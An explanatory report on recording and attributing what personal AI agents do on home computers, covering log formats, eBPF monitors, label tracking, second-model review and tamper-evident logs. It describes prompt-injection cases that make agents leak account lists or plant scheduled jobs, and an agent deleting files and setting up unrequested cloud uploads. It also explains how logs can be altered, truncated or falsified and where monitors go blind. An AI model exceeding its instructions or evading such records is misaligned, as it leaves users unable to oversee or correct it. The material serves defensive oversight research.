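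A trace records what an agent's software reported, which Wong and Chen distinguish from what was observed on the machine. They warn against treating the first as proof of the second. A shell command in a trace doesn't prove that the command ran. Similarly, if a script skipped some files because another program had them open, but still ended without an error, the trace would read "ok".

The two records can also show different counts when both are correct. If the user had deleted a file herself at 14:02:20, the system record would show 13 files removed under her name in the same minute. The process that removed each file would distinguish her deletion from the agent's, since she used the file manager and the agent used Python, but this wouldn't be reliable if she also ran Python scripts of her own. Matching the entries on time alone would attribute her deletion to the agent, so joining the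 two records takes more careful methods.

### What a useful entry contains

An entry that made sense by itself would need eight pieces of information. For one of the deleted files, it could look like this:

```
time          14:02:31
agent         home-assistant, version 2.4
session       conversation 118
instruction   "Tidy my Downloads folder"
action        delete file
target        Downloads/invoice (1).pdf
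result        deleted, not in Trash
approved by   standing rule "may run scripts", set by Anna on 3 May
```

The last line is the one most often missing from logs, and it may matter most to the user. It shows her that she wasn't asked about this file and which rule she would have to change to be asked next time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same gap in records of other work. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorized the recipient, and a booking log may record the call to the airline but not that the traveler never saw the final fare. Developers keep these records to reproduce faults, and the records can be complete for that purpose.

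*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes an entry of this kind for each tool call. The entry would link the call to the session, the agent's plan and the credential it used, and record which version of the policy allowed the call. An investigator could then search for every call that used a certain credential after the agent changed its plan. Nobody has yet shown that this design helps users or investigators.

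OpenTelemetry's conventions are the closest thing to a common standard. The spring 2026 version supplied the eight fields as follows. The agent and session fields come from its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Where the conventions put it | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of every span | Yes |
| Agent | Name, identifier and version, in the span for the agent's run | If available |
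| Session | Conversation identifier, in the same span | If available |
| Instruction | Input messages | No |
| Action | Tool name and call identifier | Recommended |
| Target | Among the tool's arguments | No |
| Result | Type of error, if the call failed; the tool's output | Error type only |
| Approver | No field in the list for tool calls | No |

By default, the log records the time and the action, usually the agent and session, and part of the result. Turning on content logging adds the instruction, the target and the output. Neither setting records who approved the action unless the developer adds a custom field for it.

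The conventions describe one tool call per span, but in the Downloads job a single call had 312 targets. Even with every option on, the span would record the text of a script as the "target". Getting a separate entry for each deleted file requires either a script that reports each deletion or a system record to combine with the trace.

The conventions aren't stable either. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) traces them to a working group that began in April 2024 with calls to language models and later added agents, tools and MCP. It also reports that version 1.37 replaced the method for recording chat history and renamed the field for the model's provider, and that each later release up to 1.41 made further changes. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42 moved the conventions to their own repository in June. According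 to Wang, they were still marked "Development" on 21 August 2026, and the new repository had no official release.

OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep the old format by default, so two agents on the same computer may record the same fact under different names. This affects anyone who wants one display for several agents. An abstract for Observability Summit North America (2026) called real-world adoption of the conventions "uneven". Greptime considers the basic ideas settled and the conventions reasonable to build on. It sells a database for such records, but its advice seems sound for developers, who can update their software when a name changes. A user can't do much if her agent's developer hasn't adopted the conventions at all.

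Privacy is also a good reason not to record everything. The names in a Downloads folder can reveal a diagnosis or a job search, and a trace that records content includes whatever the user typed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs may expose private material to developers and auditors who don't need it, and suggests extracting only the evidence a dispute requires. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says a log should distinguish information that someone withheld from information that nobody captured. If the list of deleted files is blank, the user should at least be able to tell whether the names were recorded.

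### What an ordinary computer keeps

A home computer with factory settings keeps few of these records. One is the chat history, which anyone can read. Many agents also write a log file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that most use a simple file in JSON, a text format for data, and that a faulty or malicious tool could overwrite it. A user can open the file in a text editor, but it may be hard to find in a hidden folder, and its contents look like program code. Application traces exist only if the developer built them in, and they usually go to the developer. Gateways are rare in homes.

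The operating system logs a good deal by default, but hardly ever the movement of ordinary files:

| System | What it keeps by default | What it would take to record the moves and deletions | How a user reads the default log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Sign-ins, errors, updates and similar events | Turning on file auditing and choosing the folder; Sysmon covers deletions | Event Viewer, which is included |
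| macOS | Messages from the system and from applications | A security program that uses Endpoint Security, or Apple's `eslogger` command | Console for new messages; a typed command for older ones |
| Linux | Messages from the system and its services, usually including each start of a cron job | An audit rule for the folder, or a suitably configured monitor | A typed command; some desktops include a viewer |

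A non-specialist can open Event Viewer or Console, but she will find thousands of unfamiliar entries. Setting up a file record is harder. The Home edition of Windows doesn't include the usual settings window for auditing. On a Mac, `eslogger` needs administrator rights and Full Disk Access for the terminal, so she has to give her own tools the same broad permission that caused concern with Muse. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, doesn't install the audit service by default.

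The scheduled job is much easier to find than the file operations. Windows lists such jobs in Task Scheduler, with the time of the last run. Recent versions of macOS notify the user when a program adds a background item and list the item in the settings, but a job that a script adds through the older cron system may not appear there. On Linux, a short command prints the user's cron jobs. None of these lists shows that an agent created the job. The cloud drive is also worth checking, since most consumer services show recent uploads or earlier versions of a file.

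The deleted files are the hardest to trace. When a script deletes a file, it normally bypasses the Recycle Bin or Trash, so the user may look there, find nothing and conclude that nothing was deleted. Turning on file auditing at that point would record later deletions but not the 12 that have already happened.

Much of the research on better records has been on Linux. Zheng and colleagues and Bao and colleagues tested their recorders on Ubuntu, and Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw on Debian. Wong and Chen's software also runs on Windows and macOS, but they measured it only on Linux. Many people who use agents for mail and shopping have a Windows PC or a Mac, and there is less evidence about how complete such a record would be on those machines or how much it would slow them down.

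## How can a system event be traced to the instruction behind it?

Suppose the user in the Downloads example had both a trace of the agent's tool calls and a system record of every file operation. She could still struggle to tell which of her requests led to a particular operation, because the two records share no identifier. Attribution means linking an event to the agent, session and instruction that caused it.

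Matching events to instructions by time alone is unreliable. A monitor can do better by combining several clues, or by attaching a label to each request and passing it along as the computer acts on the request. Most monitors that researchers have built for agents run on Linux and use a technology called eBPF.

### Small programs inside the kernel

eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe how this works. Each program attaches to a hook, a point that the kernel passes whenever it does a certain thing, such as starting a process or reading a file. The program then runs every time the kernel reaches that point. Before the kernel loads it, a verifier checks it and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use memory only in permitted ways. This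 matters because an error in ordinary kernel code can crash the whole machine.

The programs must be very small, and according to Bao and colleagues, each gets only 512 bytes of stack, the memory for its immediate work. They keep longer-lived information in shared tables and send the data they collect to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which does the heavier processing. Because the kernel runs them at each event, they can detect even a process that lasts only a few milliseconds.

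eBPF can also capture the text that an agent exchanges with its model. The agent encrypts this text before sending it, so a monitor on the network can't read it. But the agent first has to hand the readable text to an encryption library, usually through a function called `SSL_write`, and it gets the model's decrypted answer from another called `SSL_read`. An eBPF program can attach to both functions and copy the text as it passes. The monitor needs no encryption key and no help from the agent's developer.

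This works only if the monitor can find the functions. According to AgentSight's documentation, Claude Code and Node.js programs carry their own copies of the library, so the monitor has to locate the program file first. A developer of Heron, a similar tool, wrote on Product Hunt that software using the encryption libraries of the languages Go and Rust may never call these functions. A monitor would then record the actions of an agent built this way, but none of its prompts.

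### How AgentSight matches requests to events

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight on these two sources in 2025. One stream contains the prompts and responses, and the other contains system events such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A program outside the kernel then tries to join them in four steps:

1. It builds a process tree. When the agent starts a program, and that program starts another, AgentSight records both as descendants of the agent. A filter in the kernel discards events from all other processes.
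2. It looks at timing. An event counts as related to a model's response if it follows within a short window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. It compares text. If the response contains a file name, web address or command that also appears in a system event, this supports a link.
4. It gives the joined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model explains in words whether the events look suspicious and adds a confidence score.

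Zheng and colleagues write that the first three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". This is too strong, because each signal can fail and they did not check the links against known answers. In the Downloads job, the signals would probably work as follows:

| Event | Process tree | Time window | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts the script, 14:02:11 | Links it | Links it | Links it |
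| The script deletes `invoice (1).pdf`, 14:02:31 | Links it | Too late by about 20 seconds | No match, since the script didn't contain the name |
| Cron starts the copying, 15:00:01 | Not a descendant of the agent | Too late by almost an hour | Names might match, but the filter has already discarded the event |

Tracing the 12 deletions depends on the process tree. It shows what the user most wants to know, that the agent's script deleted the files. But if the agent had been working on two requests at once, the processes for both would have been in the same tree, and the tree alone could not have shown which request led to the deletions.

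Text matching has a further weakness, because the command a program receives may differ from the one the model wrote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell calls made by Claude Code and Codex in the everyday work of six developers on Windows. They replayed the calls with stand-in programs that only reported the text they received. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Sometimes the software between the model and the program removes quotation marks, so `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. A monitor that requires an exact match would miss such a call, and one that accepts near matches might link the call to the wrong process.

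Wong and Chen's software takes a command from the agent's trace and looks for processes that fit it, by default for up to three seconds. If exactly one fits, the software links it to the command and marks the link as inferred. If several fit, it leaves the command unlinked because the evidence is ambiguous. In controlled tests, this rule worked when the record included all the candidates. But when the researchers removed the true process from the record and left another that also fit the command, the software linked the wrong one.

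This could easily happen in practice because the recorder often misses short processes. It caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none of 30 when it checked every half second. The missed process might be the one responsible, and the only remaining candidate would then look like a certain match, so a gap in the record can lead to a false accusation as well as an unexplained event.

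AgentSight slows the computer only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. With AgentSight, understanding a code project took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer, and compiling the project 0.4% longer. Their headline figure of less than 3% is the average of these. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, and the difference was 1.1 seconds. With so few runs, normal variation in the model's response time could account for that difference.

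The joining step also makes the record much shorter. In one case study, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the attack from the first web request to the upload. A person could read 37 entries in a few minutes, though a non-specialist might not understand them.

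### Following the hourly copies with a label

AgentSight misses the hourly copying job because cron, the Linux scheduler, starts it. Cron was running before the agent and isn't one of the agent's descendants. Extending the time window wouldn't help, because the filter has already discarded events from cron and the programs it starts. Even without the filter, a one-hour window would link the request to the first copy and to most of what the computer did that hour, but would miss the second copy.

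AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues published in 2026, handles this case differently. It gives each new prompt a number when it captures the text, and passes that number to the processes, files and network connections that the agent's work touches. Here is how a label would travel through the Downloads job, if the rules worked as published:

1. At 14:02:05, the agent sends the user's request to the model. AgentLoupe reads the text before encryption, recognises a new prompt and gives it label 41. The part of the agent that sent the request now carries the label.
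2. At 14:02:11, the agent starts Python to run the tidying script. The new process inherits label 41.
3. The script writes a second script, `copy_downloads.py`. Because a labelled process wrote this file, AgentLoupe assigns label 41 to the file.
4. At 14:02:39, the script runs the command that schedules the hourly job. This command inherits the label and writes to cron's list of jobs, so the list gets label 41 too.
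5. Cron opens the changed list within a minute and picks up the label. The agent may have stopped running by then.
6. At 15:00:01, cron starts Python, which inherits label 41 and opens `copy_downloads.py`, which also carries it.
7. At 15:00:04, Python connects to the cloud drive, and AgentLoupe assigns label 41 to the connection.
8. A program outside the kernel collects everything with label 41. The upload and the request "Tidy my Downloads folder" now appear in one chain.

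These steps don't depend on how much time has passed, so the link would also hold for the copy at three the next morning. The chain would be less complete for the files in the folder. Bao and colleagues list the system calls AgentLoupe watches, which cover starting programs, opening and writing files, and using the network. The list doesn't mention renaming or deleting, so the 300 moves and 12 deletions might be missing from the record. In that case, the user could trace her uploads to their origin but couldn't tell which invoices were gone, unless another recorder had logged the deletions.

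Labels are much older than agents. Whole-system provenance tools have long tracked how one process or file influences another, and some can follow an influence over days. But according to Bao and colleagues, these tools can trace an event back only to the agent's process, because the request is inside an encrypted connection that they don't read. They could show that an agent scheduled the job, but not which of the day's twenty requests led to it.

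The labels cost more time than AgentSight's matching. Bao and colleagues timed both tools on tasks similar to those Zheng and colleagues had used, with five runs each. They also tested AgentLoupe with the passing of labels switched off:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels | AgentLoupe in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
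| Compiling the code | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

The negative figure shows how much chance affects these measurements, since a monitor can't make a compiler faster. Still, an 8% delay adds less than ten seconds to a two-minute task, and few users would notice.

Bao and colleagues tested the tracing in two case studies. In the first, their malicious hourly job connected to the attacker's computer, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the conversation in which the agent had created the job. The chain contained five exchanges with the model, so it identified a conversation rather than a single message. In the second, a command was planted in a file of standing instructions for agents during one session, and an agent read the file and ran the command in a later session. AgentLoupe gave the sessions separate chains and linked them through the file.

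These cases show that labels can link events to instructions across gaps in time and process where AgentSight fails. Bao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones. They also don't report running AgentSight on the same two attacks, so their claim that it would fail is based on its design. The argument is convincing for the hourly job, because AgentSight's filter discards events from any process outside the agent's tree.

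### When everything carries a label

A label becomes useless if it spreads to too many jobs unrelated to the agent. After step 5 of the example, cron carries label 41. Under the published rules, the next job cron starts could inherit that label, even if it is a routine clean-up the user's Linux system installed years ago. If cron starts the copying 24 times a day and other jobs 26 times, more than half of the jobs in the chain would have nothing to do with the agent.

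Researchers call this dependency explosion. A simplified example shows how quickly it can happen. An agent writes one file. Three programs read it, and each then writes four files of its own, which all receive the label because the monitor can't tell what the programs did with the information. Only one in four actually contains anything from the file that the program read. The same thing then happens to each of the new files:

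| Round | New files with the label | New files that contain anything from the agent | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 144 | 9 | 6% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 27 | 2% |

Labels in a real system would spread more slowly, because programs often read and rewrite the same files. But the pattern is realistic for software such as a search indexer or a backup program, which reads nearly everything and writes files that many other programs use.

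A monitor can limit how far labels spread, but it will lose some true links. If it stopped passing labels after the first round, it would label 12 files, 3 of them correctly, and miss the 36 affected files in the next two rounds. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt, with a reference to the old label if the two are connected. An older label cannot replace a newer one, and a label from one session cannot take over another session. Users can also exclude particular programs or set labels to expire.

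Excluding cron would solve the problem with the routine jobs. The hourly copy would keep its label, because Python would still get it from `copy_downloads.py`. But if the agent had written the whole copying command into cron's list instead of creating a script, the label could reach the copy only through cron, so excluding cron would break the link between the copy and the instruction. An ordinary user could hardly be expected to choose such settings correctly.

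Agent-Warden, a system that Cui and colleagues published in September 2026, deliberately accepts more false links. It also passes labels from processes to files and back, but when a labelled process ends, the process that started it receives the label too. This keeps a chain intact when an agent works through programs that exist only for a moment. Cui and colleagues write the basic rule as

τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ C⁽ᵗ⁾)

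Here τ lists a 1 for each process or file that carries the label and a 0 for each one that doesn't. C describes the latest event, such as process A writing file B. The product ⊗ gives the processes or files that the event newly connects to a labelled one, and ∨ ("or") sets their entries to 1. Because the rule only adds labels, a process or file keeps its label for as long as the kernel holds it in memory.

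Agent-Warden has been tested more systematically. In one fixed scenario, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Each of the monitor's two versions reproduced the expected chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines, and slowed the computer by 0.2% to 3.5%. This is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't randomly lose links in that scenario. The test gives little evidence about false links, because the researchers checked for the expected chain and did not count how many unrelated processes and files also got the label. Agent-Warden doesn't read the prompts, so it can trace an event to the agent but not to the instruction.

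Restarting the computer can also erase the labels. Agent-Warden keeps its file labels in memory and loses them on a restart, or earlier if the kernel runs short of memory. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the kernel's tables, and Bao and colleagues describe no way to restore them after a restart. A cron job survives a restart, so if the user switched off her laptop that evening, the copying would continue the next day, perhaps without the label that explained it. Cui and colleagues suggest storing labels with the files on the disk, though this would be somewhat slower.

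False links matter more when software acts on them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels to enforce rules, for example that nothing read from a file of passwords may reach the network. A false label in a display adds clutter that the user can ignore, but under a rule like this it could stop her from sending a harmless email.

### Can a second model read the record?

A correct chain still has to be interpreted. Label 41 shows that the request to tidy the Downloads folder led to the uploads, but not whether the user wanted them. Both AgentSight and AgentLoupe use a second language model to compare the request with what happened. This is attractive for people who can't read a list of system events, because the model can explain in ordinary language that the agent set up a backup nobody had asked for.

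The case studies show that this can work. In AgentSight's test, the second model flagged sending the account list to an outside server as inconsistent with the agent's task. AgentLoupe's model rated both of the attacks it examined at threat level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. But the researchers had planted all three attacks and knew what to look for, and each ended in an action that would alarm most security specialists. The model generated the confidence scores itself, and nobody has checked whether it is right 95% of the time when it gives a score of 0.95.

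None of these case studies reports how often the second model raises an alarm about a harmless run. Suppose a user's agent completes 1,000 tasks in a year and two of them are harmful. If the second model catches both but also flags 5% of the harmless tasks, the user gets about 50 false alarms and two real ones. Many people would stop reading the alarms well before the year ended. Three successes are also too few to show how many attacks the model would miss.

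Tests with known answers give a better idea of these errors. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some of which contained planted attacks. They gave ten detectors the application record, the kernel record, or both. The scores measure how often a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the average scores for four kinds of attack:

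| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passwords quietly into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading stored passwords directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting a misleading reference in text the agent looks up | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The combined record did best or almost best for all twelve kinds of attack in the study, which supports joining the conversation and kernel records. When an agent copies passwords into a log, the conversation may contain nothing unusual, while the kernel record shows the file access. A misleading reference, by contrast, changes the text the agent reads but leaves hardly any trace in the kernel record.

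General language models did worse than the averages in this table might suggest. Three Qwen models scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on the kernel record for attacks from a family they had seen no examples of. A much smaller model that King and colleagues trained for the purpose scored 0.92, and Falco's standard rules scored 0.57. So kernel records contain useful evidence, but a model not trained for this task often ranks a harmless session above an attack. Larger models may do better, as the three Qwen models were not the strongest available in 2026.

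Finding the step that went wrong is harder than detecting that something did. *AgentHallu* (2026) tested models from 2025 on both tasks, using false statements by agents as the errors. The best model reached 70.2% on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, at detecting whether a run contained a false statement. The best model identified the right step in only 41.1% of cases. Errors involving tools were the hardest to locate.

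Later results also vary widely. In *ReCast* (2026), a model from the Qwen family that read failed runs step by step found the faulty step in about 17% to 32% of them, depending on the test. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best method, which first removes details that are probably irrelevant, identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of failed runs and the responsible step in 50.0%. These studies looked for mistakes in application traces, not for the request behind a system event, so their figures are only a rough guide. They still suggest that a user shouldn't treat a model's account of what went wrong as fact.

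A model can also reach the wrong conclusion because the record is incomplete. Yang and colleagues found that judging by the agent's trace alone attributed 95.1% of the failures in their Windows sessions to the language model, although the software between the model and the program had caused more than half of them. The trace contained the command the model wrote and the error that came back, but not the altered command that the program received, so a more capable reader would have had the same problem.

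### Which instruction, exactly?

Even correctly tracing the upload to the prompt might not identify the instruction responsible, because a prompt can contain the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages, and text from web pages and emails. AgentLoupe labels the exchange as a whole. In AgentSight's case study, the user had asked only for a software project, and the instruction to send out the account list came from a web page the agent had read.

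Two recent approaches try to trace an action to its source in the conversation. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) has the investigator state a question first, because an action can have several origins. For example, the reason for an upload may be in one message and the address in another. AttriGuard, described in *Agent libOS* (2026), replays a decision under altered conditions to infer whether the user's request or untrusted text caused it. If the agent would have made the upload without reading the web page, the page probably wasn't the cause.

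No test seems to cover the whole path from instruction to system event yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey from June 2026, found no benchmark that does. King and colleagues avoided the hardest part by running each session in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate record. None of the 8,240 events across 30 sessions ended up in the wrong session's record. This method reliably links an event to a session, but it doesn't show which instruction within the session caused the event.

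A fuller test would run an agent on a computer that a person was also using, with scheduled jobs, restarts and several requests at once. The researchers would have to know the true origin of every event and count both false and missed links between events and instructions.

### Windows, Macs and agents in the cloud

Most of the people in the reported incidents could not have used these monitors, because their agents ran on Macs, phones or the provider's servers. AgentSight needs Linux and administrator rights. Zheng and colleagues point out that eBPF is not limited to Linux, but Cui and colleagues and the other groups tested their systems only on Linux.

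On Windows and macOS, the file notifications that Wong and Chen's recorder collects don't identify the process that made a change, so the recorder would tie the Downloads operations only to the session as a whole. It grades its links by the strength of the evidence, which at least keeps guesses from being mistaken for observations. Yang and colleagues studied real Windows sessions, but they examined whether commands arrived unchanged and did not trace their later effects. King and colleagues excluded agents built into desktop applications and agents that run permanently in the background, although many ordinary users have these kinds of agents.

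A developer could probably build part of such a monitor for these systems. Microsoft's Sysmon and Apple's Endpoint Security report which process caused an event, so they could supply a process tree. If the agent keeps its transcripts on disk, as OpenClaw does, the monitor could read the requests there instead of intercepting them before encryption. The hourly job would still need labels or a substitute.

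When an agent runs in the cloud, a monitor on the user's computer can record at most the connection to the provider. Wong and Chen note that the monitor cannot detect processes on the provider's machines unless the provider supplies that information. Grok Bot's overnight requests never passed through the user's computer.

Developers could avoid much of this reconstruction by recording the links as the agent works. *Agent libOS* describes software for running agents that records an explicit link from each model call to the tool call, approval and effect that followed, and reports which parts of a chain are missing. The software covers only operations that pass through it and isn't meant to prove what caused a decision. If an agent scheduled a job with cron, the record would probably end there, and the user would again need a monitor that follows activity on the rest of the computer.

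## Can the record be trusted, and who keeps it?

A reader can trace an upload to a request only if the records are reliable. An agent with access to its own log could change or delete entries, and the software that writes the log could omit events or record them incorrectly. The reader therefore has to know whether the log is complete, whether its entries were accurate when written, and whether they have been changed since.

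In the Downloads example, the agent deleted `invoice (1).pdf`. If someone later changes the log entry from "delete" to "move", the log has been altered. If the software never recorded the deletion, the log is incomplete. If the software recorded the deletion as "move" at the time, the log is complete and unaltered, but false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among the claims companies commonly make. The techniques behind such claims mostly protect against later changes.

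### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, or hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 version. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1),  h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2),  h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

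Here are three entries from the Downloads job, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

```
1   14:02:12   move     invoice.pdf to PDFs     7c1e
2   14:02:31   delete   invoice (1).pdf         a94b
3   14:02:39   create   hourly copying job      03df
```

Suppose a forger changes "delete" to "move" in the second entry. Anyone who recomputes its hash gets 5e20 instead of a94b, so the check fails. The forger can write 5e20 into the log, but the third hash was computed from a94b and no longer matches, so he has to recompute that one too, which gives 91c7. A computer can do this for thousands of entries in a moment, and the forged chain is then consistent. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original last hash, 03df, could detect the change.

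Removing the last entries is even easier. If the forger deletes the third entry, the first two still fit together, and the log no longer shows that the agent created the copying job. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against.

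For this reason, a recent copy of the latest hash has to be kept somewhere the forger can't reach. If the user's laptop sends the hash elsewhere hourly, an agent could rewrite the record of the whole Downloads job at 14:50 without contradicting the copy from 14:00.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect the older entries when an intruder takes over a computer. The computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. After sealing each entry, it replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

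Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds the current key can't work out the earlier keys or forge the entries sealed with them. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next checks the log.

The conference version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes two limits. After an intruder takes over the computer, they control what it writes to the log. Cryptography also cannot stop them from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. An agent can be a harder case than this intruder because it may have the logger's privileges from the moment the log begins, which would leave no earlier entries to protect.

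### Proving one entry among a million

To check one early entry against the latest hash in a chain, a person has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The software hashes each entry separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. With four entries, the calculation is

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂),  h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄),  root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

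Someone who has entry 2 and a trusted copy of the root needs only h₁ and h₃₄ to check that the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree. A log of a million entries has about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof for one entry is then 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a version of the tree that can also prove a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of 80 million events, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

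A user could use a short proof to show a hotel that her agent's log contains a cancellation, without handing over the rest of the log. But the hotel would need a root that she couldn't have changed afterward. Crosby and Wallach stress that someone other than the log's keeper has to collect the roots and compare them. A keeper who knows that nobody will check a new entry can tamper with it without being caught. The keeper could also show different people different versions of the log, each internally consistent.

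Sealing a personal agent's log takes very little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system used 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 272 bytes and 20 microseconds for a plain log. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds or so, which was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list in memory. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, tested a logger for personal computers on a Windows 11 desktop. Logging each action took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, mostly for writing to storage. Even at that speed, logging would take about a second a day for an agent that took 1,000 actions.

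The table compares what each technique can reveal:

| Technique | Later changes | Missing entries | Entries false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, kept only with the log | Only if the forger doesn't recompute it | Gaps in the middle, but not at the end | No |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with the latest hash or root kept elsewhere | Yes, up to the last copy | Entries removed after the copy, but not entries nobody wrote | No |
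| Secret key that changes after each entry | Yes, for entries from before a takeover | Deletions, once a trusted machine checks | No |
| Full copy of the log on another machine | Yes, and the original text survives | Entries removed after copying | No |
| Second record by an independent writer | Yes, where the two records overlap | Yes, for actions that pass through the second writer | Often |

### Entries nobody wrote

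Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a log can pass an integrity check and still be false. They added a hash chain to an agent's control program and made the program falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 chains passed the check, because nobody had changed the logs after the program wrote them.

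Real programs can unintentionally leave things out of their logs. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent for programming, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the control program rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls didn't run, so no actions were missing from the logs, but the logs didn't show everything the model had tried to do. Among 365 unaltered records from several agents, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

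Some loggers omit refused actions by design. Zhang's logger records only actions that pass its checks, so in one test, five attempts to change protected targets left no entries, though a user might well want to know about them. The logger also accepts an agent's own report of what a command did. It checks the report's format, but not whether the output cited in the report exists.

Entries can also disappear when a computer is busy. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested several system loggers under heavy load in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their own logger, Nitro, lost almost no events, while the others lost between 31% and 98%. The remaining log still passes the check if the logger drops events before sealing them, but if it drops them afterwards, the check fails even though nobody has tampered with the log. A home computer is rarely this busy, but an agent compiling a large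 program can start thousands of short processes.

A careful reader can't be relied on to notice a missing or false entry, because the altered record usually reads like any other. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and models whether each record was altered. Three people read each copy, and by majority they suspected 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Two models suspected 49% of the altered records. A third model suspected 85% of them, but also 42% of the originals.

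### What a second record can settle

To find such faults, Dai and colleagues kept a second record outside the control program's reach. One part logged every message between the program and the model, and another logged which processes started and which files changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own log, counting anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an addition or a change.

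Dai and colleagues tested this comparison on 84 runs, using rules they had fixed beforehand, and it found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It reported no false additions in the unaltered logs, and the omissions it found in 15 of them were real gaps left by SWE-agent. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. The researchers reduced those 37 to one by adding exceptions after reading the logs, so the later test is better evidence. Each log format needed its own rules, which an ordinary user could hardly write.

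Both parts of the second record mattered. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached the model or the agent's log, so the record of messages contained the same false result. But the process record showed that the test had ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. All these experiments used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about an agent that handles mail for weeks.

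No large system for private users seems to work this way yet. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model also found none, but no person rechecked the answers to this question.

Zhao explains why a log written only by an agent can never prove that the agent behaved. Suppose an agent sends two emails with the user's approval and logs both. Then suppose it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the log can't tell which happened. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers the same two entries either way.

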